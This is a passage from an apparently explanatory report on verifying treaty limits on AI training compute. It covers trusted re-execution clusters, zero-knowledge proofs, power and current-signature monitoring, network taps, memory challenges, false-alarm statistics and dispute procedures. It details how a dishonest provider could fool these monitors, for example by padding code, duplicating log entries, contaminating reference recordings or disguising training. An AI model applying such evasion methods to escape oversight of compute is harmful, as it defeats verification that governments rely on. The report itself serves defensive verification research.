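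The provider also has to store the prompts and answers, which Baker and colleagues estimate adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of inference. They compare the cost of keeping a byte on a solid-state drive for a month with the cost of processing it with a 70-billion-weight model on an H100. Storage costs about $0.000000000004 per byte and processing about $0.00000002, roughly 5,000 times as much. They assume the chip runs at full capacity, which understates the cost of processing and so overstates the relative cost of storage.

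Their estimate allows two bytes per token, enough for the text itself. A network tap could require much more storage. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the provider has to be able to reproduce everything the tap hashed, and that services which display answers word by word often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of additional text. At Baker and colleagues' prices, storing 200 bytes per token for a month would add about 2% to the cost of inference. The messages are nearly identical, so compression should remove most of this cost.

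### Building and supplying the cluster

Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so the chips for a 1,000-chip cluster would cost $30 million. If the provider, the verifier and a third party each insisted on their own set of machines, the chips would cost $90 million, which is 3% of the price of the provider's 100,000 chips. These figures exclude the building, network equipment, guards and staff. Several providers could share a cluster, or one provider could use it for several runs.

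The three-rack cluster mentioned earlier would be large enough to check inference but may be too small to check training. If each side had one rack of 72 chips, the 300 checks in the example would take 37.5 days with a million segments and more than ten years with 10,000.

Records also have to reach the cluster. Each training check needs checkpoints from the start and end of the segment. For 300 checks, these total about 1,460 terabytes, which would take 32 hours to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. For inference checks, the provider has to transfer the model's weights only once, and the prompts and answers add very little data. If the cluster is in another country, the two sides would also have to arrange secure transport.

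All these costs may be smaller than the cost of making training repeatable, which affects every chip the provider uses. In the example, a 5% slowdown would cost $21.6 million, almost three times as much as the cheapest combination of re-running and storage.

The overhead a provider would accept depends partly on politics. Shavit expects 1% to be much easier to accept than 20%, and he cites arms control research suggesting that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

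### The delay before a verdict

If the cluster starts only after training ends, the provider may deploy the model long before the 270 days of checking are over. The cluster could instead check segments during training. To keep up in the example, it would need 3,000 chips if the run were divided into 10,000 segments, or 30 if it were divided into a million. Thirty H100s have about 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, barely enough for one checkpoint, so with a million segments, memory would determine the cluster's minimum size.

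A verifier that spreads 300 checks evenly over 90 days makes 3.3 a day. If 10% of the segments are false throughout the run, the cluster will draw its first false segment after three days on average, or after 30 days if 1% are false. The verifier could make more checks early in the run to stop a violation sooner. Shavit similarly suggests inspecting chips on a rolling basis, with a lower threshold, to catch a forbidden run before it reaches the agreed limit.

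### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the provider's secrets off the verifier's machines, but producing them has taken too much computing time. The 803-second proof mentioned earlier, made with a 2024 system called zkLLM, took thousands of times as long as the computation it checked, a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model.

VeriLoRA, presented in 2026, extended such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning, a limited kind of training in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it proves one training step for a model of the same size in about 250 seconds. For full training, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

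Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because their proofs require exact arithmetic and they first convert the model to whole numbers. A treaty verifier wants to know what the chips calculated, including the rounding.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design to overcome both problems. They claim that it would add only a single-digit percentage to the provider's training costs, and they expect that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. It works as follows:

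1. Before training, the provider commits to the data, the starting weights and a complete description of one training step.
2. During training, the chips calculate Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step, a set of results and some random positions in it.
4. The provider repeats the relevant calculation on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program.
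5. The program checks that the values match the committed roots and that the arithmetic at the chosen positions is correct, including the rounding. It then produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which reveals none of the values.

The design saves most of its computing by sampling values within each step, so the formula from the start of this section applies here too. With 4,605 random positions, an error affecting at least 1% of the values has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of going undetected. If the error affects 0.1%, the same guarantee requires 46,052 positions. The team estimates that proving a step with sampling takes roughly 1/100,000 as much computing as checking every value.

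### Testing the single-digit claim

The estimated overhead for the provider is 2–10%, which is the sum of three parts. Only the largest, the cost of making training exactly repeatable, comes from a measurement of complete training steps. The team trained a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s and found that the slowdown grew with the length of the texts:

| Tokens per text | Normal step (milliseconds) | Repeatable step (milliseconds) | Slowdown |
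|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

Developers also train models on much longer texts, for which the slowdown could be larger. Tests on eight chips are a weak basis for predicting how thousands will behave. Large runs often split each layer across several chips, and the team found that the best available repeatable method of combining those chips' results reduced communication speed by 64%. The team suggests that this could add 6–10% to the time per step, though the effect might be small if the chips can calculate while they communicate. A custom program might avoid the loss, but the team has not built one yet.

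The second part of the overhead comes from hashing intermediate results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give an overhead of 1.6–3.3% for one version of the hashing program, but use 0.5–1.5% in their total because they expect to optimise the program. With the higher figures, the total overhead would be 3.2–11.5%, so it might no longer be in single digits.

They treat the third part, storage, as negligible. The provider would keep the weights from the last 100 steps, a total of 81 terabytes. But elsewhere they assume that a step takes about a second. At that speed, the provider would have to write 810 gigabytes every second, and the stored weights would cover less than two minutes of training. Checking an older step would require a replay from a permanent checkpoint, with the costs described above.

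The overhead also excludes the proofs. The team estimates that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-weight model, with only 2,048 tokens, would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. A trusted cluster could re-run that step in seconds, since training on that many tokens takes a single chip roughly ten seconds. The proof therefore uses more than two million times as much chip time as the work it checks.

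Real training steps contain millions of tokens, and part of the proof requires more computation as the batch grows, because each number in the gradient is a sum over all the tokens. By the team's formula, one proof for a batch of 4 million tokens would take about 17 days on the same chips and cost more than $800,000. The verifier could instead ask for a proof of one small, randomly chosen part of the batch, but this would check very little of the step.

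Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the total low by asking for few complete proofs. Their example for a $100 million run of 100,000 steps includes 10 full-step proofs, 10,000 checks of single operations and several hundred checks of intermediate size, at a total cost of $326,000. Ten full-step proofs have a 95% chance of detecting a violation only if it affects at least a quarter of the steps. The smaller checks cover more steps but examine only a fragment of each. For a rule that only limits total computing, the team argues that simpler tests would be enough, such as comparing the number of steps visible in the network traffic with the number declared.

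The cost figures also depend on a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not measured and say may be optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradients, for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The team calls this proof its riskiest milestone and says that failure would force it to redesign the protocol. The current design does not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which the team describes as increasingly important for frontier AI.

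## Computation that never enters the log

A trusted cluster or a zero-knowledge proof can only test work that the provider has declared. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and has promised not to train a new frontier model. It serves customers on 5,000 of them and logs every query accurately. It trains a forbidden model on the other 5,000 and logs none of that work. The share of log entries that are false, p, is zero, so the chance of catching a false entry by re-running k entries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero for any k.

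To find the missing work, the verifier has to compare the log with what the chips did. In compute accounting, it estimates how much work all the known chips did, subtracts the work that verified log entries account for, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. In the example, the entries account for only half of the chips' time. But the provider could claim that the queries kept all 10,000 chips busy at half the speed, and the verifier could refute this only if it knew how much chip time the queries should have taken.

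Counting the hours chips were busy is the easier part. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that distributes power to each server, and protecting the meters with cameras and packaging that reveals tampering. Inspectors may also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and they could compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

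Working out how many hours the declared work needed is much harder, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into operations the model requires. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. They describe three ways to account for the hours despite this uncertainty.

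### Assuming efficient use

The verifier can assume that the provider ran its declared work efficiently and calculate how long that would have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The provider declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the cluster has confirmed it by re-running segments. The meters show that 10,000 chips were busy for 625 hours, a total of 6.25 million chip-hours.

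| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.25 million | 0 |
| 50% | 5.00 million | 1.25 million |
| 60% | 4.17 million | 2.08 million |

If the true utilisation was 40%, the declared run used all of the provider's chip time, and a verifier that assumed 50% would wrongly suspect the provider of hiding a fifth of it. If the true utilisation was 50%, the run took only 5 million chip-hours, and a verifier that assumed 40% would miss the other 1.25 million. At 50% utilisation, those hours are enough for 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, close to 90% of what training PaLM took by Shavit's figures.

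In general, a provider that achieves a higher utilisation than the verifier assumes can hide this share of its chip time:

hidden share = 1 − (assumed utilisation / actual utilisation)

Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume high utilisation. To avoid accusing honest providers, it would use the best utilisation that anyone achieves in practice on similar work, not the theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help a less efficient provider reach that level. This would give technology to a rival, but they think the efficiency gains would be limited, at least for training, where about 50% utilisation is already common.

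The problem is worse for inference, because a provider may have good reasons to run its chips well below peak speed, such as giving each customer a quick answer. If an honest service runs at 10% of peak and the verifier assumes 30%, two thirds of the chip time will look suspicious.

Re-execution can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. While the cluster repeats a sampled job, it can count the operations and record how long they take on the same type of chip. If the log lists 216 chip-hours for a training segment and the re-run takes 180, the provider has to explain the other 36. This comparison needs a margin because a small cluster may not match the speed of thousands of connected chips. The measurement also applies only to the submitted program. A provider could submit a deliberately slow version and use a faster one in its data centre, so the verifier still needs its own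 estimate of how fast efficient code could run.

### Estimating operations from power

Another approach is to estimate how many operations the chips did instead of how long they were busy. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier can measure the chips' energy use and multiply it by the number of operations they do per unit of energy. It then compares the total with the declared number of operations.

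The two numbers can differ even for an honest provider. Training programs often repeat part of a calculation because fetching a stored result from memory would take longer. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, which is about a third of the work, the chips do about four operations for every three that the model requires. If the verifier allows for this, a provider that repeats nothing could hide a job a third the size of the declared one. The agreement could forbid repeated operations, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, so this approach suits inference better.

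The energy per operation also varies. It depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the provider controls and an outside meter cannot see. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a provider could hide in this way. Suppose the declared work could honestly cost anything from 1.0 to 1.5 joules per trillion operations. The verifier has to accept a reading at the top of this range. The provider does the work at 1.0 and saves 0.5 joules on every trillion operations. If hidden work in a more economical format costs 0.5 joules per trillion, the provider can do one hidden operation for every declared one:

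hidden operations = declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) / lowest cost of hidden work

The full formula adds a term for uncertainty about the power used by cooling, idle circuits and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues found from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that monitoring with only a power meter could miss hidden work equal to up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as in the usual 16-bit format. This upper limit assumes the worst value of every unknown, so a real machine may not reach it. But they also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity while using the same energy as honest work.

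Re-execution can lower their limit, because a verifier that re-runs the declared work at a known operating point of the chip learns how much energy the work uses. This narrows the range of energy use consistent with honest operation. With re-execution and all their other restrictions on the provider, the limit fell to 0.059. On a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is still as much computation as 5,900 chips could do at their theoretical peak, enough for a large-scale project as Baker and colleagues define it. The calculation also assumes that the declared work actually ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

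Baker and colleagues describe another trick that works even if the verifier knows how much energy each operation uses. Suppose one server's energy reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The provider runs 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, hiding 200 of its 400 operations. The verifier could reject declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

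### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can also look at the pattern of a chip's activity over time. Training, for example, alternates between calculating gradients and updating the weights, and the two phases draw different amounts of current. The verifier would then count an hour of chip time as explained only if its pattern fits a job that the cluster has verified.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped around the chip's power cables recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, ran a small language model, trained it or did other work. A detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm at anything sufficiently different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised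 in five ways. It also detected all 188 short periods of training hidden in inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results depend on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. The program used 340 five-second stretches of such work to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the recordings, as a dishonest provider might, the program stopped detecting the best-hidden training run altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would not have noticed the failure. Testing the program on known training would not necessarily reveal the failure either, because the program still flagged ordinary, undisguised training more than 99% of the time. The test training has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work does.

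A trusted cluster could record the reference itself while it re-runs sampled jobs, which would keep the provider from adding training to it. Baker and colleagues propose something similar but warn that altered chips could falsify the recordings. It is also unclear whether a reference recorded on the cluster would fit the provider's chips. Even on the single chip Kimpson tested, using a reference from four minutes of one session led to false flags on 29% of the same kind of work on other days, though references from several sessions worked much better.

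The verifier could instead use a program that recognises training in general. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 open models and 25 non-AI programs on one H200. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed short bursts of LoRA fine-tuning with inference. A version of the program trained on other disguises detected only 48–88% of it, depending on the model, but adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises in the study also reduced training speed by 28–69%.

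Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so a power meter for the whole building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power use during large training runs, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A provider could hide a run in up to 73% of five-minute periods by greatly varying the amount of work in each step, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93–267% more computing. All the power readings came from a simulated data centre, so the method still needs to be tested on a real one.

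None of these tests used a frontier model or a provider that adjusted its disguise to the detector. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a provider might compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours, still produce the expected signature, and use the saved hours for secret work. They recommend research into whether this is feasible. They also propose combining signatures with the first option, because a change that raises utilisation above the assumed value may also change the power pattern.

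### Jobs that look larger than they were

All three options need an accurate figure for the size of each declared job. A provider can undermine the accounts by forging records that overstate how much computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues identify several ways to do this and propose a check for each.

The simplest way to hide computation is to declare the same job many times. A provider could calculate one answer, copy it into 10,000 log entries and use the saved chip time for something else. Each entry would match when the cluster re-ran it. The cluster should search the whole log for identical or nearly identical jobs and allow only a few duplicates. An honest provider would have little reason to repeat a job, since it could store and reuse the first result.

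A provider could also pad its code with calculations that contribute nothing to the result. The provider would skip them, but the cluster would run them and measure a longer running time than the provider needed. A compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, can often find calculations whose results the program never uses, and an AI model could inspect the code for others. A careful provider might let the padding change the result slightly, so that it is not strictly unused. The verifier could also check whether the finished model performs as well as models usually do after that much training. Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of these tricks to detect.

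A third method is to declare a model that uses a lot of compute but whose answers can be predicted with less, like the small model hidden inside a large one described earlier. Requiring the provider to log activations as well as answers makes this harder, because the provider would have to predict the activations with less compute too.

Providers also have to account for work unrelated to AI. If a provider uses some of its AI chips for physics simulations, the verifier needs to know that those hours were not used for training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider could move such work to other kinds of chip, or that the cluster could re-run stretches of a simulation between saved states, much as it does for training. Inspectors could examine work openly if it isn't sensitive.

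### Monitoring links and memory

Network taps and memory tests could reveal hidden work more directly. Cankaya and colleagues point out that their taps at the data centre's boundary directly prevent only the export of hidden work's results, not the work itself. A provider could train a forbidden model and keep it inside the building, or send it out slowly through whatever variation the checks still allow in the answers sent to customers.

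Taps on the internal links could record training, because chips that train a model together exchange gradients over those links. Someone would then have to show that the recorded data came only from declared jobs. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of internal taps to later work. The taps would also miss any job small enough to run without sending data over a tapped link.

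Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the links instead of recording them. The data centre would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and four bytes per token, a group's answers need about one megabyte a second. The gradient of a model with 405 billion weights is about 810 gigabytes, so sending it once over a link of that speed would take around nine days. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so it would be impossible across groups.

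Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not have to see any code. Each group of chips could still train smaller models on its own, and Scher and Thiergart warn that new distributed training methods are making it easier to train across separate groups.

A timed memory challenge checks what is in a chip's own memory at a particular moment. The verifier sets a deadline for a calculation on data that should be in that memory. If the provider has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, fetching it delays the answer. The test for deleted secrets in the trusted cluster uses the same principle.

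*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) combines a memory test with three timed puzzles that keep the chip's processors busy. One requires many guesses in parallel, one a long chain of steps, and one large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models. Each puzzle contains a fresh random value, so the provider cannot compute the answer in advance. If another job is using the chip, the answer should arrive late.

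Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside realistic work, including language model inference, and found that the delays gave useful information about how busy a chip was. They call the measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim they would withstand every attack. The puzzles use power and take time away from customers' work. The verifier cannot tell from a late answer whether the competing job was declared, so the tests seem most useful for chips or memory that the provider says are free. The provider could pause its hidden work if it knew when a test was coming, so the verifier would have to test at unpredictable times.

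### Data centres the verifier does not know about

Compute accounting covers only the chips the verifier knows about. To find secret data centres, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves, because few companies take part in making them and because many small data centres could train a model together. Inspectors would count the existing chips, install cameras to check that none left, and monitor new ones from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, including employees of suppliers who might know about an undeclared site. To protect whistleblowers, providers could regularly send relevant staff to a building the verifier controls, where anyone could report a violation without standing out.

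## From a mismatch to a finding of violation

A mismatch can have several causes, and a result that reads only "mismatch" does not distinguish between them. The provider may have invented the entry. But its software may also have logged the wrong version of a program, a failed drive may have lost part of the record, or a chip may have miscalculated.

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and warns that the threat of detection deters a provider less if it can blame any mismatch on a malfunction. Cankaya also warns that false accusations will quickly destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation.

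### How often honest machines fail

At the higher of the two memory error rates that Baker and colleagues cite, thirty per billion hours, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about one memory error every two weeks. Large training runs are interrupted much more often than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion weights, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes.

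Smaller clusters fail too. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. At that rate, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would have about eight failures during 2.7 days of re-runs.

A crash is obvious, and the operator can restart the job, but the restart complicates the log. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 90-day run would have 7,200 interruptions, and the provider would have to record which work it discarded and repeated. Salpekar and colleagues' method keeps most of the chips training while a failed group recovers, so the amount of data processed varies from step to step. A re-run that assumed a full batch at every step would not match the original run, even if the provider was honest.

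Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines it as a processor producing wrong results without any sign of a hardware problem, and notes that Google reported encountering it every week or two while training its Gemini models. Silent corruption also caused six of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. In a later job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

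The Llama 3 run had six corruptions, or about one per 3.5 million chip-hours. Suppose unnoticed corruptions occur at the same rate and each spoils one logged segment. The 216-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example would then contain about 60 bad segments. If the provider divided the run into 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would hit about two bad ones on average. With a million segments, the chance of hitting any would be about 2%. Shorter segments therefore reduce both false alarms and the compute needed for re-running.

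### Counting false alarms

Suppose the cluster wrongly reports a mismatch once in every 10,000 checks of honest entries. The chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

For 3,200 checks, the number Cankaya and colleagues use as an example, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. If the verifier made that many checks every month, the chance over a year would be 98%.

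The number of mismatches is more informative than whether any occurred. The table compares an honest provider with one that falsified 0.1% of its entries, assuming that false alarms are independent and that the cluster recognises every false entry.

| Mismatches in 3,200 checks | Honest provider | Provider with 0.1% false entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3% |
| One | 23% | 10% |
| Two | 4% | 18% |
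| Three or more | 0.4% | 68% |

Exactly one mismatch is more than twice as likely with the honest provider as with the dishonest one. If the verifier opened an investigation only after three mismatches, it would wrongly investigate the honest provider in 0.4% of rounds and catch the dishonest one in 68%. With 6,400 checks and a threshold of four mismatches, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.4% and the detection rate would rise to 92%.

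Repeating a failed check also helps. If faults in the cluster are random and independent, a correct entry will fail twice in a row only once in 100 million checks. But repetition cannot correct an error in the log itself. If one of the provider's chips miscalculated during the original run, or the log lists the wrong software version, every correct re-run will differ from the logged result.

For inference, the cluster can pool evidence from many answers, because random differences partly cancel out in an average. Suppose the average scores of honestly logged answers typically vary by 0.02, and a compressed model adds 0.01. That increase is too small to detect from one answer, but the average over 100 answers varies by only about 0.002, so the increase is clearly detectable. Pooling doesn't cancel out the effect of a bug that shifts every answer's score in the same direction.

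The two sides could also reduce false alarms by widening the tolerance. If honest errors followed a bell curve, a tolerance about 28% wider would reduce false alarms from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But a dishonest provider could use the extra room in every entry. Hardware faults also don't follow a bell curve, and a tolerance wide enough to accept a fault that makes weights jump by ten million would accept almost any forgery. It is therefore better to keep the tolerance tight and investigate the entries that exceed it.

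### An escalation procedure

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a shutdown of data centres. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree on a procedure that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice. Combining these ideas with the technical checks gives a procedure like this:

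1. The cluster re-runs the entry on another machine of the same type. If the mismatch disappears, the cause was probably a temporary fault in the cluster, and both sides record it.
2. The cluster runs the entry on other hardware, or emulates the provider's chips in software.
3. The verifier asks the provider for an explanation by a fixed deadline.
4. The cluster draws a denser sample from the suspect period.
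5. The provider discloses more, within limits that the two sides agreed beforehand.
6. Either side refers the matter to a joint commission.

Companies already use something like the first steps to keep training runs going. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes machines with known faults, restarts the job, undoes recent code changes and, if nothing else works, replays the job on groups of machines. Across 19 large training jobs, removing machines flagged by live checks resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting 22.7%, and undoing code changes 9.2%. Only 1.2% of failures required a replay.

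The replay finds a faulty machine by testing groups of machines in two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, each group contains four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. In the second round, each group contains every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives a wrong result. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault appears in both rounds, but silent corruption is often intermittent. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to locate one case.

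ByteDance's engineers could also resume training without knowing exactly what had gone wrong, but a treaty verifier needs to know the cause. Symptoms alone often don't reveal it. In ByteDance's largest jobs, the engineers' code caused invalid memory accesses in 41 cases, and the infrastructure caused them in 21.

Emulation could make the second step more informative. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports reproducing language model inference from several types of Nvidia chip to the last bit, using only software. Earlier emulations covered only single components of a chip. The method requires a sufficiently detailed log and software that avoids certain operations whose order varies. The rounding errors are then characteristic of the setup, so if a mismatch disappears when the cluster emulates a different chip or program version, the provider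 probably logged the wrong setup.

The cluster should be able to test the provider's explanation for a mismatch. Suppose the provider says the mismatch arose because it forgot to log a software update for three days in March. The cluster can re-run other entries from those days with the new version, and they should all match if the explanation is true. The verifier has to choose these entries at random. Otherwise, the provider could offer only entries it knew would match.

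A chip fault also leaves a characteristic pattern. If training is exactly repeatable, a refereed dispute can trace the mismatch to a single operation, and the rest of the record should follow correctly from the wrong value. An error this small hides almost no computing. However, someone could plant a small change in the weights and blame a chip, so the provider should also hand over the chip for testing. Salpekar and colleagues find unreliable servers by running the same repeatable training on many servers and looking for checkpoints that differ.

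Denser sampling helps when the false entries are concentrated in time. If 0.1% of a year's entries are false and all of them fall in one week, they make up about 5% of that week's entries. The cluster then needs 57 draws from that week for a 95% chance of finding a false entry, compared with 2,995 from the whole year. This requires the provider to still have the records, so a mismatch should suspend any scheduled deletion. Baker and colleagues add that the cost of such investigations gives providers a reason to keep careful logs. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it takes a new inventory of a nuclear facility after an ambiguous finding.

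At the fifth step, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the tests release more information. The two sides could then authorise people to inspect the records, starting with the provider's own employees who worked on the suspect job. In the most extreme case, the verifier would read the provider's code, which would then no longer be confidential.

If the suspected violation is urgent, the verifier could demand that the provider switch off some or all of its data centres during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so one mismatch should not be enough for a verifier to demand this. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Otherwise, a provider could carry out a large violation as a series of small ones, none of which is clear enough to punish.

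### A commission for disputed cases

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission as a forum for such disputes under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the commission handled compliance issues, procedures for dismantling weapons, and ambiguous situations. The CIA's declassified paper *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* describes it as a direct forum that had proved useful in clarifying questions and removing ambiguities. The American side followed instructions approved by the president, so the commission was not an independent court.

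The commission depended on political support. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that it was particularly active under President Carter, but that the Reagan administration greatly reduced its role between 1981 and 1985. Public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion even harder. Some disputes lasted for years. Instructions for the treaty's third five-year review, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, show that the United States was still trying to get the Soviet Union to dismantle radars at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel.

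One advantage of an AI commission is that its experts could repeat a disputed computation as often as they liked. But the evidence would be secret, so neither side could easily convince other governments that it was right.

### Missing records and refusals

A dishonest provider can avoid a mismatch by deliberately losing the record, but some losses will be accidental. Drive failures caused 30 interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, and many of the drives had stopped accepting new data because of a software fault. The agreement could require providers to keep copies on separate machines, so that an honest provider would be much less likely to lose every copy.

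If a provider reports a record missing only after the draw, it may have deleted the record because the cluster selected it, so the verifier should count the entry as a mismatch. If the provider reports the loss before the draw, an accident is more plausible, but a dishonest provider could report all its false entries as lost. Compute accounting can deal with this by treating the chip-hours that lost records were supposed to explain as unexplained.

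A refusal to cooperate is a simpler case. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define it as a procedural violation and presume that it conceals a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The provider would then be in breach even if the verifier never learned what the record contained.

The two sides could extend Cankaya's budget for faults in the cluster to also cover unexplained mismatches and missing records. Suppose the cluster makes 3,200 checks a month, drawn in proportion to chip-hours, and one honest entry in 10,000 fails without explanation. An honest provider would have about four such failures a year. If the budget were ten a year, the provider would exceed it about once in 500 years.

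A provider that falsified or withheld 0.1% of its log would have about 38 additional failures and would almost certainly exceed the budget. To stay within the budget on average, it could add about six failures to the four an honest provider would have. Those six correspond to roughly 0.016% of its declared chip time, or the work of 16 chips in a fleet of 100,000. The provider could still make excuses for that many failures, but not for enough to hide a large project.

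### Could a false alarm cause a crisis?

Rival governments might treat an ambiguous technical finding as proof of cheating, especially if they already expect cheating. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning. A reader of Cankaya's draft argues that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any escalation procedure can attribute to cheating, whoever runs it.

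The steps that follow a mismatch add new evidence. A random fault is unlikely to recur in a second run, and a denser sample can show whether the problem extends beyond one entry. These steps help less with systematic errors. If the cluster's software misreads a certain kind of record, sampling more entries will produce more false mismatches and make the verifier more confident of the wrong conclusion. Re-running entries with independently written software is therefore more important than sampling more of them.

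Without a verification system, states would still have suspicions, and they would have to rely on intelligence reports that the accused state could not examine. A procedure agreed in advance gives an honest provider a way to clear itself. Keeping the early steps confidential would reduce the public pressure that hampered the Soviet-American commission.

The procedure is least reassuring when time is short. If a government believes its rival is weeks away from a decisive advantage, it may not wait for a commission that could take months. Deadlines for each step and a limited right to demand a pause would help, but the worried government would still have to trust that its rival had actually paused.
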